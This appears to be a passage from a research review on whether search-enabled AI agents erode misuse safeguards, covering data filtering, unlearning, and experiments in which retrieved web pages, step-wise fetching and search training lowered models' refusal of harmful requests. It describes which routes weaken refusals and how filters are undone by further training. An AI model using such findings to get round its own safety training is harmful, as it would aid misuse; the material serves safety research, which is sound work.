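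Another protection is to keep some questions private. Of LitQA2's 248 questions, 199 are public and 49 form a held-out test set, according to *Aviary* (2024).

### What agents still get wrong

**False citations** are easy to miss because readers may take a reference as proof. Skarlinski and colleagues had PaperQA2 write encyclopaedia articles about 240 human genes. Experts then checked a sample of statements from these articles and the matching Wikipedia pages, without knowing which source each statement came from. The citation did not support the statement in 13.5% of cases for the agent's articles, compared with 24.9% for Wikipedia. Of the agent's 23 such errors, 12 were faults of reasoning, 10 were statements that were probably true but had a wrong or overly broad reference, and one was trivial.

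If only reasoning errors count, about 7% of the agent's statements were unreliable. A project that depended on six of its statements would have about a 65% chance that all six were sound, if errors occur independently. An expert might notice an unsound statement, but a novice probably would not. These figures are for a 2024 system, and current agents may make fewer reasoning errors.

**Ignoring good evidence** is a separate problem. *LiveBrowseComp* tracked whether agents used a document that supported the right answer after retrieving it. In four models, the evidence appeared in the agent's reasoning or answer within the next three rounds only 25% to 32% of the time. Agents may therefore overlook sound sources, in addition to trusting false ones as Zhu and colleagues found with planted documents.

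**Deep research sometimes failed to notice missing information** in OpenAI's tests for social bias. Some questions were ambiguous, and the correct answer was "unknown" because the text did not contain enough information to decide. The model got 63% of these right, compared with 95% of the questions that had a clear answer. The questions were about people and stereotypes, so the rate may not carry over to research tasks, but a tendency to answer anyway would be a serious fault in an agent that has to recognise its own knowledge gaps.

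Results are mixed when the material is not English text. GPT-5.5 had the top score, 45.7%, on *K-BrowseComp* (2026), a set of questions based on Korean contexts. It scored 84.4% on the original BrowseComp. The two tests used different questions and software, so language and local context may explain only part of the gap. All eleven models in *LiveBrowseComp* scored higher on BrowseComp-ZH, a similar test in Chinese, than on the English original. *BrowseComp-V³* (2026) requires agents to combine images with text. People solved 68.0% of its tasks and outperformed every model tested, including GPT-5.2.

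The ability to find **paywalled and unindexed work** is harder to measure with these tests. BrowseComp uses questions whose answers its writers expected a web search to reach. LitQA2 gives the same mark to an agent that can't open the right paper as to one that never looked for it. The people who took LitQA2 could use their universities' subscriptions, but an agent without such access would have to rely on free copies, abstracts and other papers that repeat the result. Other papers may not repeat the obscure findings in LitQA2.

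### From harmless questions to hazardous fields

These results make it reasonable to assume that a leading agent can find most scattered public facts in a field it knows fairly well. This supports much of the third premise, that agents have a general search skill. The results are much weaker evidence about how many of the facts needed in a hazardous field are public.

Every question in BrowseComp has an answer that its writer already knew and expected to be online, so a score of 91% is a success rate on facts that can be found. Suppose half the facts a task needs are on the open web and the rest are secret or unrecorded. An agent that finds 91% of the public facts would have about 46% of the total, and even a perfect search would find only 50%.

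The questions also make it unusually easy for an agent to tell when it has found the right answer. If the answer is a television series, for example, the agent can check it against every property in the question. Someone trying to learn why a procedure failed has no such list, and several explanations may be plausible. LitQA2 is a better guide in this respect, because the agent has to judge whether a passage answers the question, but it is still multiple choice.

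Some harmless tests cover subjects close to a hazardous field without testing what an attacker would need. One of the six sources behind *LiveBrowseComp* is a public register of software vulnerabilities. Answering questions drawn from it, such as the name of an affected product or the year of a flaw, requires careful searching but no ability to exploit the flaw. Similarly, an agent can answer LitQA2's multiple-choice questions about biology papers without having to make an experiment work.

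A question about a television series is unlikely to trigger a refusal, but in a hazardous field, refusal training or a classifier may stop the agent before it can search. A score on harmless questions is therefore closer to an estimate of what the agent could find if those protections failed.

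## Experiments that give filtered and unlearned models the missing text

Finding a page helps a research agent only if its model can use what the page contains. According to the ununlearning argument, a model kept ignorant of a subject should still be able to use text about it. Researchers have tested this by putting text about the missing subject in the context of such models. Models that never learned the subject used the text well, but some models that researchers had altered after training could not use it at all.

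### A model that never learned the subject

The fullest test is *Deep Ignorance*, which Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues released in August 2025 and published at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2026. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in whether a filter had removed biology documents that could help someone develop a biological threat from the training data, so the researchers could attribute differences in knowledge to the filter.

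The filter had two stages. The first checked each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms, which another language model had extracted from scientific papers on the subject. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and went straight into the training data. The rest went to a classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, that classified them by meaning. Public advice on covering a cough, for example, might contain listed terms and still pass.

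On one labelled test set, the word list caught 98% of the documents on the subject, but more than half of the documents it flagged were harmless. The classifier was meant to reduce such mistakes. Even with both stages running throughout, filtering added less than 1% to the computation used for training.

The researchers compared a "strong" and a "weak" version of the filter. The strong filter used only the word list and removed 8.4% of documents from the main stage of training and 9.4% from a final stage that used higher-quality text. The weak filter was the same in the main stage but added the classifier in the final stage, where it removed 5.0% of documents.

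They then gave the models closed-book questions from the biology part of WMDP. Always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the original questions, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version of the test, they scored each possible answer separately so that a model could not compare the options. Guessing would score 25% on either version.

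| Model | Multiple choice | Answers scored separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0% | 36.3% | 56.1% |
| Strong filter | 35.4% | 24.4% | 55.5% |
| Weak filter | 34.0% | 26.8% | 57.9% |

The weak filter halved the model's margin over guessing on the multiple-choice version and removed about five-sixths of it on the other version. The model's average score on four standard tests of general knowledge hardly changed. But the unfiltered model did not know much about the subject either, because the researchers had trained it only until it scored about 50% on the original questions. A larger model might learn more from the documents a filter misses.

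After 10,000 steps of further training on papers about the subject, every model had improved, but the filtered ones still scored noticeably below the unfiltered one. Circuit breaking, which the researchers had applied to an unfiltered model for comparison, stopped working after much less training.

The test was small, using only about 1/1,800 as much text as the models were originally trained on, and the researchers acknowledge that anyone who can run a short training job can probably run a longer one. They think the main obstacle would be collecting good specialist text, and note that the WMDP questions and papers cost more than $200,000 to assemble. The result may not hold for other kinds of model. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) found that further training could undo filtering at relatively low cost in models trained on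 protein sequences instead of ordinary text.

### Handing over the passage

A research agent can read the missing material when it needs it, without retraining. To test whether filtering would still help in that case, the researchers took 1,000 abstracts from scientific papers on the filtered subject and had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write multiple-choice questions from them. The questions were meant to be ones that an expert could answer without the abstract, and that a non-expert would find hard without it but trivial with it. Each model took the test closed-book and then open-book, with the abstract in its context.

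The filtered models scored close to chance closed-book, but nearly as well as the unfiltered model when both had the right passage. The small remaining difference may reflect some benefit from already knowing the subject.

Adding circuit breaking made the filtered models do badly even when the answer was in their context, because circuit breaking works the same way whether information comes from the weights or the context. Filtering resists retraining and circuit breaking resists supplied text, so the two methods partly cover each other's weaknesses. However, no defence in the study held up against a combination of attacks.

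The test measured reading but not searching. The researchers' summary of *Deep Ignorance* compares the test to retrieval that always works perfectly, with no noisy, misleading or conflicting text. A filtered model may be worse at finding the passage.

The reading was also easy by design, since each abstract contained the answer to its question and the model only had to match it to one of the options. A practical task might require combining several long papers, working out which details apply and noticing what they leave out. Background knowledge probably matters more for that, so the gap between filtered and unfiltered models could be wider. On the other hand, these were small models that hadn't been trained to follow instructions, and a larger one would probably read better. The result is good evidence that a model can understand a clear passage about a subject it doesn't know, but little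 evidence of how well it could use the same text for harder tasks.

The researchers also see a possible advantage. A company that hosts its own model could filter out a sensitive subject, then connect the model to a specialist database only for users it trusts, such as vaccine researchers. Other users could still get any of this information that is on the open web through the model, unless the company blocks the model from reading it there.

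### Absent and suppressed knowledge

Filtering and circuit breaking give different results because they leave the weights in different states. Filtering aims to make knowledge absent by keeping it out of the weights during training. Refusal training and circuit breaking suppress knowledge, so it remains in the weights in some form but the model no longer shows it. Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from the weights, but often leaves some of it there.

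A low score on direct questions doesn't show whether a model has lost a fact or only stopped stating it. One way to find out is to ask questions that depend on the fact without asking for it. If a model cannot name the country someone comes from but can still name the continent, it may have kept the fact. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied six unlearning methods to three models and compared direct questions with six types of indirect question. On one model, one method reduced accuracy by 59% on direct questions but by only 28% on one indirect type. Other methods reduced accuracy more on some indirect questions than on direct ones. A single score can therefore make unlearning look more or less thorough than it is.

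*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* compared filtered models, which had never learned medicine, with a model that had learned it and then undergone unlearning. The unlearned model started out worse at predicting medical text but improved steeply almost as soon as retraining began, while the filtered models improved gradually. At the largest size, the unlearned model needed about a thirteenth as much text as the most strictly filtered one to catch up with an ordinary model. This faster relearning also suggests that much of the unlearned knowledge was still there.

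In principle, training a model only on old enough text guarantees that it has seen nothing about a later invention. *Introducing talkie* describes a 13-billion-parameter model trained on text from before 1931, decades before the programming language Python existed. Its developers put randomly chosen Python functions in the context as examples and gave the model 100 attempts at each problem in a standard programming test. One problem included a function that encodes a message by shifting every letter five places along the alphabet, and the task was to write a function that decodes it. A model trained on the old text solved it by copying the supplied line and changing the plus sign to a minus.

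That is a small change to a supplied example, and the developers warn that contamination of the training data by later text is a persistent problem. Even so, the result extends the finding of *Deep Ignorance*. The filtered models in that paper knew ordinary biology and lacked only one part of it, while this model should have known nothing about programming languages. It could still produce a working program when given examples to copy and many attempts.

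### When using the forgotten text is the goal

In Peng and colleagues' tests, some unlearning methods damaged the models' reading far more than others. Another model graded the answers from 0 to 1, and the table gives the average grades for Qwen3-8B, one of the two models tested. Nathaniel Li and colleagues published RMU with the WMDP benchmark as a method for removing hazardous knowledge. It disturbs the model's activations on the chosen subject. NPO trains the model to disfavour the unwanted answers, and UNDIAL trains it towards adjusted ones.

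| Method | From memory | With the answer supplied | Answer supplied, after the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.14 | 0.84 | 0.95 |
| UNDIAL | 0.38 | 0.97 | 0.98 |

In both models, the better each of these three methods removed memorized knowledge, the more it harmed reading. Like circuit breaking, RMU disturbs the model's activations, and both methods left models unable to use a passage that contained the answer.

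The repair shows that the two effects can come apart. Ordinary unlearning balances forgetting some material against keeping the rest, and Peng and colleagues added a third term. Training then lowers the total

J = −λ_f L_f + λ_r L_r + λ_c C

Here L_f is the model's error on the material to forget, and the minus sign means that training increases it. L_r is the error on the material to keep. C measures how far the model's responses differ from those of the original model when the forgotten material is in the context. Each λ sets how much its term counts. Ordinary unlearning is the case where λ_c is zero, and raising λ_c trains the model to respond to supplied text as it did before unlearning. After the repair, RMU still scored only 0.01 from memory. The repair undid some of the forgetting for NPO, whose score from memory rose from 0.14 to 0.20.

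Peng and colleagues wanted this outcome because they were considering "benign but protected" content, such as copyrighted chapters and personal records. Someone might ask a company to remove their income from a model and later paste in their own tax form for help. The model should be able to read the income from the form without having retained it from training. Their study therefore counts a high score with supplied text as a success.

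For hazardous knowledge, the same score is a failure. A developer could keep λ_c at zero or, in principle, train the model to use such text badly, much as circuit breaking does. That would also affect a vaccine researcher who wants help with a published paper.

A developer may need the same model to read personal records it has forgotten but not to read certain technical material. The developer would then have to separate the two by subject. Published results are also easy to misread, because a new unlearning method that "preserves utility" may be better for privacy but a weaker safeguard against misuse.

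The experiment used models of up to 8 billion parameters and mostly gave them short, correct passages. Peng and colleagues also tried longer passages, some with conflicting statements. All the models did worse on these, but the repaired ones still did much better than the unrepaired ones. Unlearning therefore doesn't inevitably damage a model's ability to read supplied passages, and a developer can't assume that a newer method will cause this damage.

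### Filling a gap by reasoning

A model may also work out missing knowledge for itself. Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*, tested this with 20 basic algorithms from computer science, such as Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. They made copies of three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters and trained each copy to forget one algorithm. An automated judge rewarded answers that were readable but revealed nothing about that algorithm. After this training, 90% to 96% of answers to questions about the forgotten algorithms revealed nothing about them.

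Each copy then received programming problems that called for the algorithm it had unlearned, with a time limit meant to rule out slower solutions. The model could run code, submit a solution, receive comments on what had gone wrong and try again. It made 128 attempts per algorithm with no hint, 128 with a general hint about the approach, and 128 with a step-by-step explanation in ordinary language. The table gives the average success rates.

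| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 30.1% | 38.8% | 72.5% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 6.6% | 13.3% | 46.6% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 35.2% | 40.5% | 73.2% |

Nine of the 20 algorithms were never recovered by any of the three models without a hint. Difficulty seems to explain much of this. Of the 12 algorithms that a programming website rated as easier, 11 were recovered by at least one model, but none of the six rated hardest were. One of the nine was Strassen's method for multiplying large tables of numbers quickly. A general hint did not help, but Gemma-4-12B recovered the method in 88% of attempts when given a step-by-step explanation.

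For a research agent, the step-by-step explanation is like a detailed page on exactly the right subject, and the general hint is like an overview page. The large difference between them suggests that finding a detailed source matters much more than finding one that is only related, at least for models of this size.

Feedback that kept the model trying longer helped less. Qwen3-4B-Thinking gave up sooner when it received no comments on its failed attempts, and succeeded 20.5% of the time, compared with 30.1% when it commented on its own work and 36.6% when a stronger model did so. It recovered half of the algorithms in all three cases, so better feedback raised its success rate on algorithms it could already recover but didn't increase their number.

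The researchers also left the knowledge in place and only prevented models from writing the algorithm's name. The average success rate across four models fell by 23 percentage points. They conclude that models depend heavily on names to recall knowledge.

Unlearning may have left traces, so some apparent reinventions could be partly memory, and Zhao and colleagues treat the success rates as an approximate upper limit on what these models can reinvent. Unlearning could also have damaged the models' programming ability and lowered the success rates, though their success with detailed explanations suggests that most of that ability survived. Larger models would probably reinvent more.

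Algorithms are also easier to work out by reasoning because they follow from logic, whereas many facts in laboratory science come from measurement and a model can't deduce them. For example, an agent could reason that bread dough rises faster in thin air, but to find out how much water a particular mill's flour absorbs, it would need a published measurement or a baker to measure it.

### Larger models and live search

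As of December 2026, no published study appears to have given a filtered model and an otherwise identical unfiltered one the same live search in a hazardous field. None appears to have run an open-book comparison of such a pair with models much larger than those in *Deep Ignorance*, either. These pairs are expensive because each version must be trained from scratch. The pretraining runs for *Deep Ignorance* took place under a computing contract worth $476,000, and its models were small even for their time. Companies that could afford larger pairs have commercial and legal reasons not to reveal how they train their models.

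Some evidence suggests that filtering works better on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, researchers trained models of 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their method removes individual words and phrases from the training data. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed about one seven-thousandth of the computation to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. When the researchers removed whole documents instead, the unfiltered model needed about one-thirtieth.

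The study did not include an open-book test. One would be especially useful because the strictest filtering hides medical words throughout training, so the model might struggle to read a medical page at all. When answering health questions, the filtered models could repeat medical terms but almost always used them wrongly. Larger models might do better.

Filtering had a smaller effect in an experiment at Anthropic, where Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) removed material on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from training data. This reduced the models' margin over guessing on a test of harmful knowledge by a third. The weak filter in *Deep Ignorance* reduced the margin by half on multiple-choice questions. The tests and models differed, so the comparison is only rough.

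OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with roughly 120 billion parameters, is the closest published case to a large filtered model with live search. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that OpenAI filtered hazardous biology out of the model's training data and used roughly half as much data from several biology datasets. To estimate the worst that could happen after release, they trained the model further on biology tasks with a web browser. It then did about as well on average across four outside biology tests as o3, one of OpenAI's leading closed models at the time.

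They also compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a model with similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved. If the reduction had worked, gpt-oss should have done worse on biology, but the two performed about the same. The models differed in other ways and half of the biology data remained, so this was not a controlled test of filtering, but it suggests that merely reducing a large model's exposure to a subject may achieve very little. The study can't show how much of gpt-oss's performance on biology came from search, because it didn't include an unfiltered version of the model with the same browser.

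Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, conclude from results like these that filtering can work, but that its success may depend on how developers do it. Removing an entire area of science seems to last better than removing a narrow topic. They leave open whether larger models, which can learn a fact from fewer examples, need more thorough filters. They also doubt how well filtering suits subjects such as cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use much the same knowledge. Developers seldom report how much they removed, which makes their results hard to compare. Some have not yet filtered for specific dangers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sexual content and personal data, and lists filters tailored to individual harms as future work.

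A live-search experiment would need to score the filtered and unfiltered models, each with and without search. For instance, if filtering lowered the score by 20 points without search and by 5 points with it, a quarter of the effect would remain when the models could search. The open-book test in *Deep Ignorance* suggests that little of the effect would remain once the agent had the right page. More might remain if filtered models were poor at finding that page.

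O'Brien (2026) is less hopeful about filtering than in 2025, saying that it prevents learning but is insufficient for open-weight models. The original argument was that a model with a search tool would add little, because people could use the tool themselves. O'Brien now says this gave too much weight to the chatbots of the time, and mentions getting a great deal of help from newer systems despite already knowing how to code.

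## Experiments on refusal when a model can search

In several experiments, models declined fewer harmful requests with retrieved text in their context than without it, although the size of the change varied greatly between models. In principle, a search tool shouldn't affect refusals, because refusal training doesn't depend on the model lacking knowledge.

### From no retrieval to the open web

Yu, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Degradation in AI Agents*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini and four open-weight models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Llama, Gemma and Mistral families. They ran each model first without retrieval, then as an agent that could search Wikipedia, and then as one that could search the open web.

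Search made the answers more accurate. On a 1-to-5 scale, the Llama model's score rose from 2.15 to 2.95 on questions drawn from Wikipedia and from 3.30 to 3.68 on questions drawn from the wider web.

The researchers then gave the models two sets of harmful requests. XSTest contains 200 short unsafe prompts, and SafeArena contains 250 harmful tasks that someone might give a web agent, such as spreading misinformation. Two other sets, BBQ and part of AIR-Bench, contain questions that invite stereotyped or discriminatory answers. The table shows the five models' average refusal rates. The last column shows the rates when the researchers used a safety prompt to instruct the agent to consider ethical and legal concerns before searching and to check its answer before giving it.

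| Test | No retrieval | Wikipedia | Open web | Open web with safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest (harmful) | 97% | 80% | 78% | 86% |
| SafeArena (harmful) | 84% | 63% | 61% | 70% |
| BBQ (bias) | 90% | 70% | 63% | 76% |
| AIR-Bench (bias) | 75% | 53% | 52% | 58% |

Most of the drop occurred with Wikipedia alone, and the open web added little to it. The safety prompt reversed between a quarter and a half of the drop.

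An answer that is not a refusal can still be harmless. Yu and colleagues also scored the safety of each answer from 1 to 5, where 4 means nothing in it was harmful. With web access, the average fell only from 4.91 to 4.58 on XSTest, but from 4.54 to 3.81 on SafeArena. Scores for avoiding bias fell further, from 4.38 to 3.17 on BBQ and from 3.85 to 3.12 on AIR-Bench, but these are harder to interpret. For example, one question asked whether men or women are more likely to be victims of domestic violence. The researchers call the agent's answer statistically supported but worry that it could reinforce a stereotype, and it isn't obvious that refusing would have been better.

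The same caution applies to their most striking claim, that agents built on safety-trained models often behave less safely than "uncensored" models, which other people had altered to stop them refusing. In the main tests, the refusal rates support this only for the bias questions. On both sets of harmful requests, every agent in those tests refused at least slightly more often than the uncensored version of the same model. But in a further test, a Llama agent that searched Wikipedia by meaning instead of by keyword refused less often than the uncensored Llama on both sets (68% against 78% on XSTest, and 36% against 54% on SafeArena).

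Access to Wikipedia reduced refusals less in larger models. Yu and colleagues compared four sizes of Gemma with and without Wikipedia. The smallest, with 1 billion parameters, refused 99% of XSTest prompts without it and 68% with it, while the largest, with 27 billion, refused 100% and 94%. On SafeArena, the gap between the two refusal rates shrank from 58 percentage points in the smallest model to 21 in the largest. Yu and colleagues stress that the gap never closed, but it shrank by more than half on both tests, and leading models have far more than 27 billion parameters.

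### Harmless documents

Retrieved pages might weaken refusal simply because some contain the harmful answer. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (An, Zhang and Dredze, 2025) checked this with 5,592 harmful questions and eleven models. Each model was given every question once alone and once with the five best-matching paragraphs from Wikipedia. For 94.7% of the questions, none of the paragraphs contained a harmful answer.

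Eight of the eleven models gave unsafe answers markedly more often when given the paragraphs. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for five of them, with questions split by whether any paragraph was unsafe.

| Model | No documents | Safe documents | Unsafe documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 0.3% | 7.9% | 31.5% |
| Llama-3-70B | 1.8% | 6.9% | 34.6% |
| Mistral-V0.3 | 20.5% | 35.0% | 73.9% |
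| GPT-4o | 3.6% | 11.4% | 38.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.3% | 0.7% | 6.8% |

Unsafe documents were the most likely to lead to unsafe answers, but they were rare, so harmless documents accounted for 82% of Llama-3-8B's unsafe answers. When the researchers read a sample of these answers, they found that the models sometimes adapted harmless information for a harmful use. The models also added material from their own weights, despite being prompted to use only the documents.

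An and colleagues suspect that safety training doesn't carry over to this kind of task. Models learn to refuse from examples in which someone asks a harmful question directly, and a request to answer from a set of sources looks different. However, their experiment can't separate the effect of the documents from any effect the instruction to use them may have.

One model, Gemma-7B, seemed to become slightly safer when given documents, but it was bad at reading them. It declined 22.2% of harmless questions whose answers were in the documents, usually because it wrongly concluded that the information wasn't there. A low rate of unsafe answers can therefore reflect incompetence, and a more capable successor with the same safety training might give more unsafe answers.

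### The subject of the page

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Relevance as a Vulnerability*, looked for what makes a web page weaken a model's refusal. They took 320 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set, and collected 1,405 real web pages on the same subjects. A grading model rated each page from 1, for pages that oppose the harmful act, to 5, for pages that supply what the request asks for. The researchers fixed the page for each trial so that a model's skill at searching couldn't affect the result.

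Eight open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters then answered the requests under several conditions. Another model scored each answer from 1 (full refusal) to 5 (full compliance).

| Condition | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| No page | 1.80 |
| Unrelated page, fetched by the model | 1.72 |
| Relevant page, already in the prompt | 2.47 |
| Relevant page, fetched before the harmful request arrived | 2.44 |
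| Relevant page, fetched in response to the harmful request | 2.66 |

The share of answers scoring 3 or more rose from 28.7% in the first row to 47.1% in the last. Pages that supplied the requested material had the largest effect, with an average score of 2.91. Pages that opposed the act, such as safety warnings and fact-checks, still produced an average of 2.25, well above the score with no page.

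Nawal and colleagues think a page on the right subject brings out harmful knowledge the model already has. They examined two Qwen models in cases where an opposing page had made the answers more harmful. The answers averaged more than 4, while the pages averaged about 2 on the same scale, so the harmful detail probably came from the models' weights. Both models also gave more harmful answers on subjects they had shown they knew in a separate test. The larger model averaged 4.15 on those subjects and 2.25 on the rest.

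Refusal training and data filtering can therefore complement each other. If developers had filtered a subject out of a model's training data, the model would have little knowledge of it to reveal in response to a safety warning. It would need a page that contained the answer, and *Deep Ignorance* showed that filtered models can use such pages. None of the refusal experiments used a filtered model, so the combined effect is unknown.

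The result also depends heavily on one model family. Four of the eight models were versions of Qwen 2.5, and opposing pages raised their scores by an average of 0.70, compared with 0.20 for the other four. Gemma-3-12B's score fell slightly.

### Length, relevance and steps

Three explanations for these results are common: long inputs weaken the effect of safety training, relevant text makes the model more likely to answer, or breaking a task into steps hides its purpose.

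The length of the retrieved text explains little of the weakening in refusal. If it were the main cause, unrelated pages should weaken refusal about as much as relevant ones, but in Nawal and colleagues' experiment they didn't weaken it at all. That comparison has a flaw, because the researchers told the model to answer from the page, and a model given an irrelevant page may decline only because the page contains nothing useful. But they also had six models fetch an encyclopaedia article about bicycles, then sent the harmful request without mentioning the article. Harmfulness averaged about 1.7, close to the same models' average with no page. Shortening relevant pages to 400-word summaries removed only about a third of the increase in harmfulness.

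Some evidence does suggest that length matters. An and colleagues found that more documents led to more unsafe answers, although their documents were also relevant. Yu and colleagues, however, found that a single document caused most of the drop in refusals, and that further searching and reading reduced refusals only slightly more.

Relevance has much stronger support, but it covers two different effects, since a relevant page may contain the answer or only discuss the subject. In *RAG-Safety-Bench*, Indira Saravanan and Fraser (2026) separated these effects by writing harmful questions whose answers appear in Wikipedia and controlling which articles a model received. The table shows how often five open-weight models correctly answered 346 such questions.

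| Model | No documents | Unrelated documents | Same subject, no answer | Answer included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 25.7% | 2.0% | 8.7% | 74.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.4% | 0.3% | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 26.0% | 0.9% | 18.8% | 90.7% |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.4% | 3.2% | 12.7% | 41.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 15.9% | 2.3% | 17.3% | 82.9% |

Supplying the answer greatly increased harmful answers from every model. Part of the increase comes from new knowledge, since a model can't reveal a fact it doesn't have. But when given the answers, Phi-4-14B got 91.9% of a set of harmless questions right and only 41.0% of the harmful ones, which suggests that it still refused to give about half of the harmful answers it could have given. Questions about radiological weapons, explosives, chemical weapons and cyberattacks were among those with the largest increases in harmful answers.

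Documents on the same subject without the answer had a much weaker effect than Nawal and colleagues would predict. Three automated judges rated how harmful each response was, and the majority rating was used. By this measure, Gemma, Llama and Ministral returned to roughly their usual level or below it, Phi was slightly worse than usual, and only Qwen was clearly worse. The disagreement between the studies is smaller than it looks, because Qwen was also the family most affected in Nawal and colleagues' experiment. The studies also used different questions. HarmBench requests are often open-ended, so a model can draw on general knowledge, while many of the Wikipedia questions require a specific fact that a small model may never have learned.

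A research agent's job is to find pages that contain the answer, so those pages matter most. Better search should therefore expose weak refusal training more often, even if pages that only discuss the subject turn out to be mostly harmless.

The evidence on steps is mixed. Nawal and colleagues found that answers were about 0.2 points more harmful when the model fetched the page in response to the harmful request than when the page was already there. They call this commitment bias, meaning that a model seems less likely to refuse a request once it has begun to act on it. Adding an unrelated exchange before the request accounted for only about a third of the benefit of fetching the page earlier, so a second chance to refuse was not the main reason for that benefit.

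Yu and colleagues also tested agents with more tools and more freedom to plan. On XSTest, refusals fell from 97% with no tools to 88% for a web agent, 85% for an agent with several tools and 79% for Operator, a commercial OpenAI agent. But the answers from the agent with several tools were almost as safe as those of the model alone, scoring 4.91 against 4.95. Operator also differed from the others in ways besides its tools.

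These experiments do not show that working in steps hides a task's purpose, because the models could read the whole harmful request before they answered. A fair test of the third explanation, which these studies did not run, would use a system where a lead agent hands out small questions to other agents, each of which might see only a harmless-looking fragment.

### Models trained to search safely

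Research agents built on open models have answered harmful requests that their base models refused, but how much refusal weakens depends heavily on how developers trained the model. Some models do not show the effect, and training can remove it, so relevant text does not inevitably weaken refusal.

Zhan, Budiman-Chan and colleagues (2025), in *SafeSearch*, found that training a search agent only to be useful made it more harmful. They then used reinforcement learning to reward safety and usefulness together, with an extra penalty for unsafe search queries. In a 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced harmful output by more than 90% across three test sets, and the agent answered ordinary questions about as well as one trained only for usefulness. This is the most direct evidence that the weakness comes largely from a lack of safety training. Training an open model to search better may therefore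 weaken its refusals unintentionally.

Commercial models vary too. Nawal and colleagues gave six of them pages that opposed the requested act. The table shows how much the pages changed the harmfulness of the answers, on the same 1-to-5 scale, for requests about cybercrime and about chemistry and biology.

| Model | Cybercrime | Chemistry and biology |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +0.33 | −0.12 |
| o4-mini | +0.10 | 0.00 |
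| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +0.24 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +0.32 | +0.48 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.88 | +0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | +0.94 | +0.31 |

In three of the six models, refusal on chemistry and biology did not weaken, although all six became somewhat more harmful on cybercrime. This suggests that search does not weaken refusal equally in every field, probably because developers train models hardest to refuse requests about weapons, while questions about computer security are often legitimate and harder to judge. However, the test used only opposing pages, and pages containing the answer might have had a larger effect.

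A well-trained model may also decline before it searches, so that no page can influence it. When Nawal and colleagues let models decide whether to search in response to a harmful request, Qwen2.5-3B searched 85.1% of the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 26.7% and o4-mini 1.4%. The main experiments supplied the page or told the model to fetch it, so they probably overstate the risk from models that usually decline before searching.

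OpenAI trained its deep research model on safety examples written for browsing, along with examples from earlier models. It then asked red-teamers, people who try to provoke unsafe behaviour, to seek risky advice, such as help with planning an attack, and to rank the responses of several models. They ranked deep research safer than GPT-4o in 59.2% of comparisons and safer than o3-mini in 45.4%. An even split would be 50%, so the lead over GPT-4o was modest.

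All the models in that exercise could browse. The ranking shows that an agent built for long searches can be safer than an older model with web access, but not whether deep research would have refused more often with browsing turned off.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra handled harmful requests in agentic settings, such as requests for help with violent attacks or fraud, more safely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI scored the model's actions as well as its final replies. It ran the tests without the classifiers and other outside safeguards that protect the released product, so the improvement comes from the model itself. Again, OpenAI did not publish a comparison with retrieval turned off.

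The evidence suggests that retrieval exposes a gap in safety training that developers can largely close, at least in models they control. This evidence is weakest for the models that matter most, because the independent comparisons of models with and without retrieval cover only small open-weight models and commercial ones from 2025 or earlier. Indira Saravanan and Fraser left out commercial models because sending them the benchmark's questions would have broken the providers' terms of service.

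## What past weapons programmes show about know-how

Even if an agent finds the right instructions and its model doesn't refuse to use them, someone still has to make them work. Since the early 1970s, sociologists have studied scientists who tried to repeat technical work from written accounts, first in ordinary physics and later in nuclear and biological weapons programmes. The sociologists repeatedly found that even detailed instructions weren't enough on their own. But these cases are few and mostly old, and an agent could now find some of the missing knowledge.

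### A laser that nobody built from papers

In early 1970, a Canadian defence laboratory announced a new type of gas laser. For *The TEA Set* (1974), Collins interviewed members of seven British laboratories that had built one or were trying to. Nobody Collins spoke to had managed to build the laser from written sources alone, although several had tried and much had been published. The laser was not large or very expensive, and someone who had already built the simpler version could make another in a few days.

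Some of the difficulty in copying the laser was deliberate. The early articles gave enough detail to establish who had built it first, but not enough for a rival to build one. Laboratories let visitors in and answered their questions truthfully, but some withheld anything the visitors didn't ask about.

In other cases, the people with a working laser did not know what made it work. One laboratory passed on equations for the shape of the electrodes and gave the impression that the electrodes had to be machined very precisely. A group that tried to do this could not overcome the difficulties. Meanwhile, another British laboratory filed its electrodes roughly to shape, an American one used lengths of aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked.

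Most of this was what Collins later called relational tacit knowledge, and it was passed on through personal contact. Collins mapped twelve transfers of know-how between laboratories. Four involved someone moving temporarily to work elsewhere, and the rest relied on visits and telephone calls.

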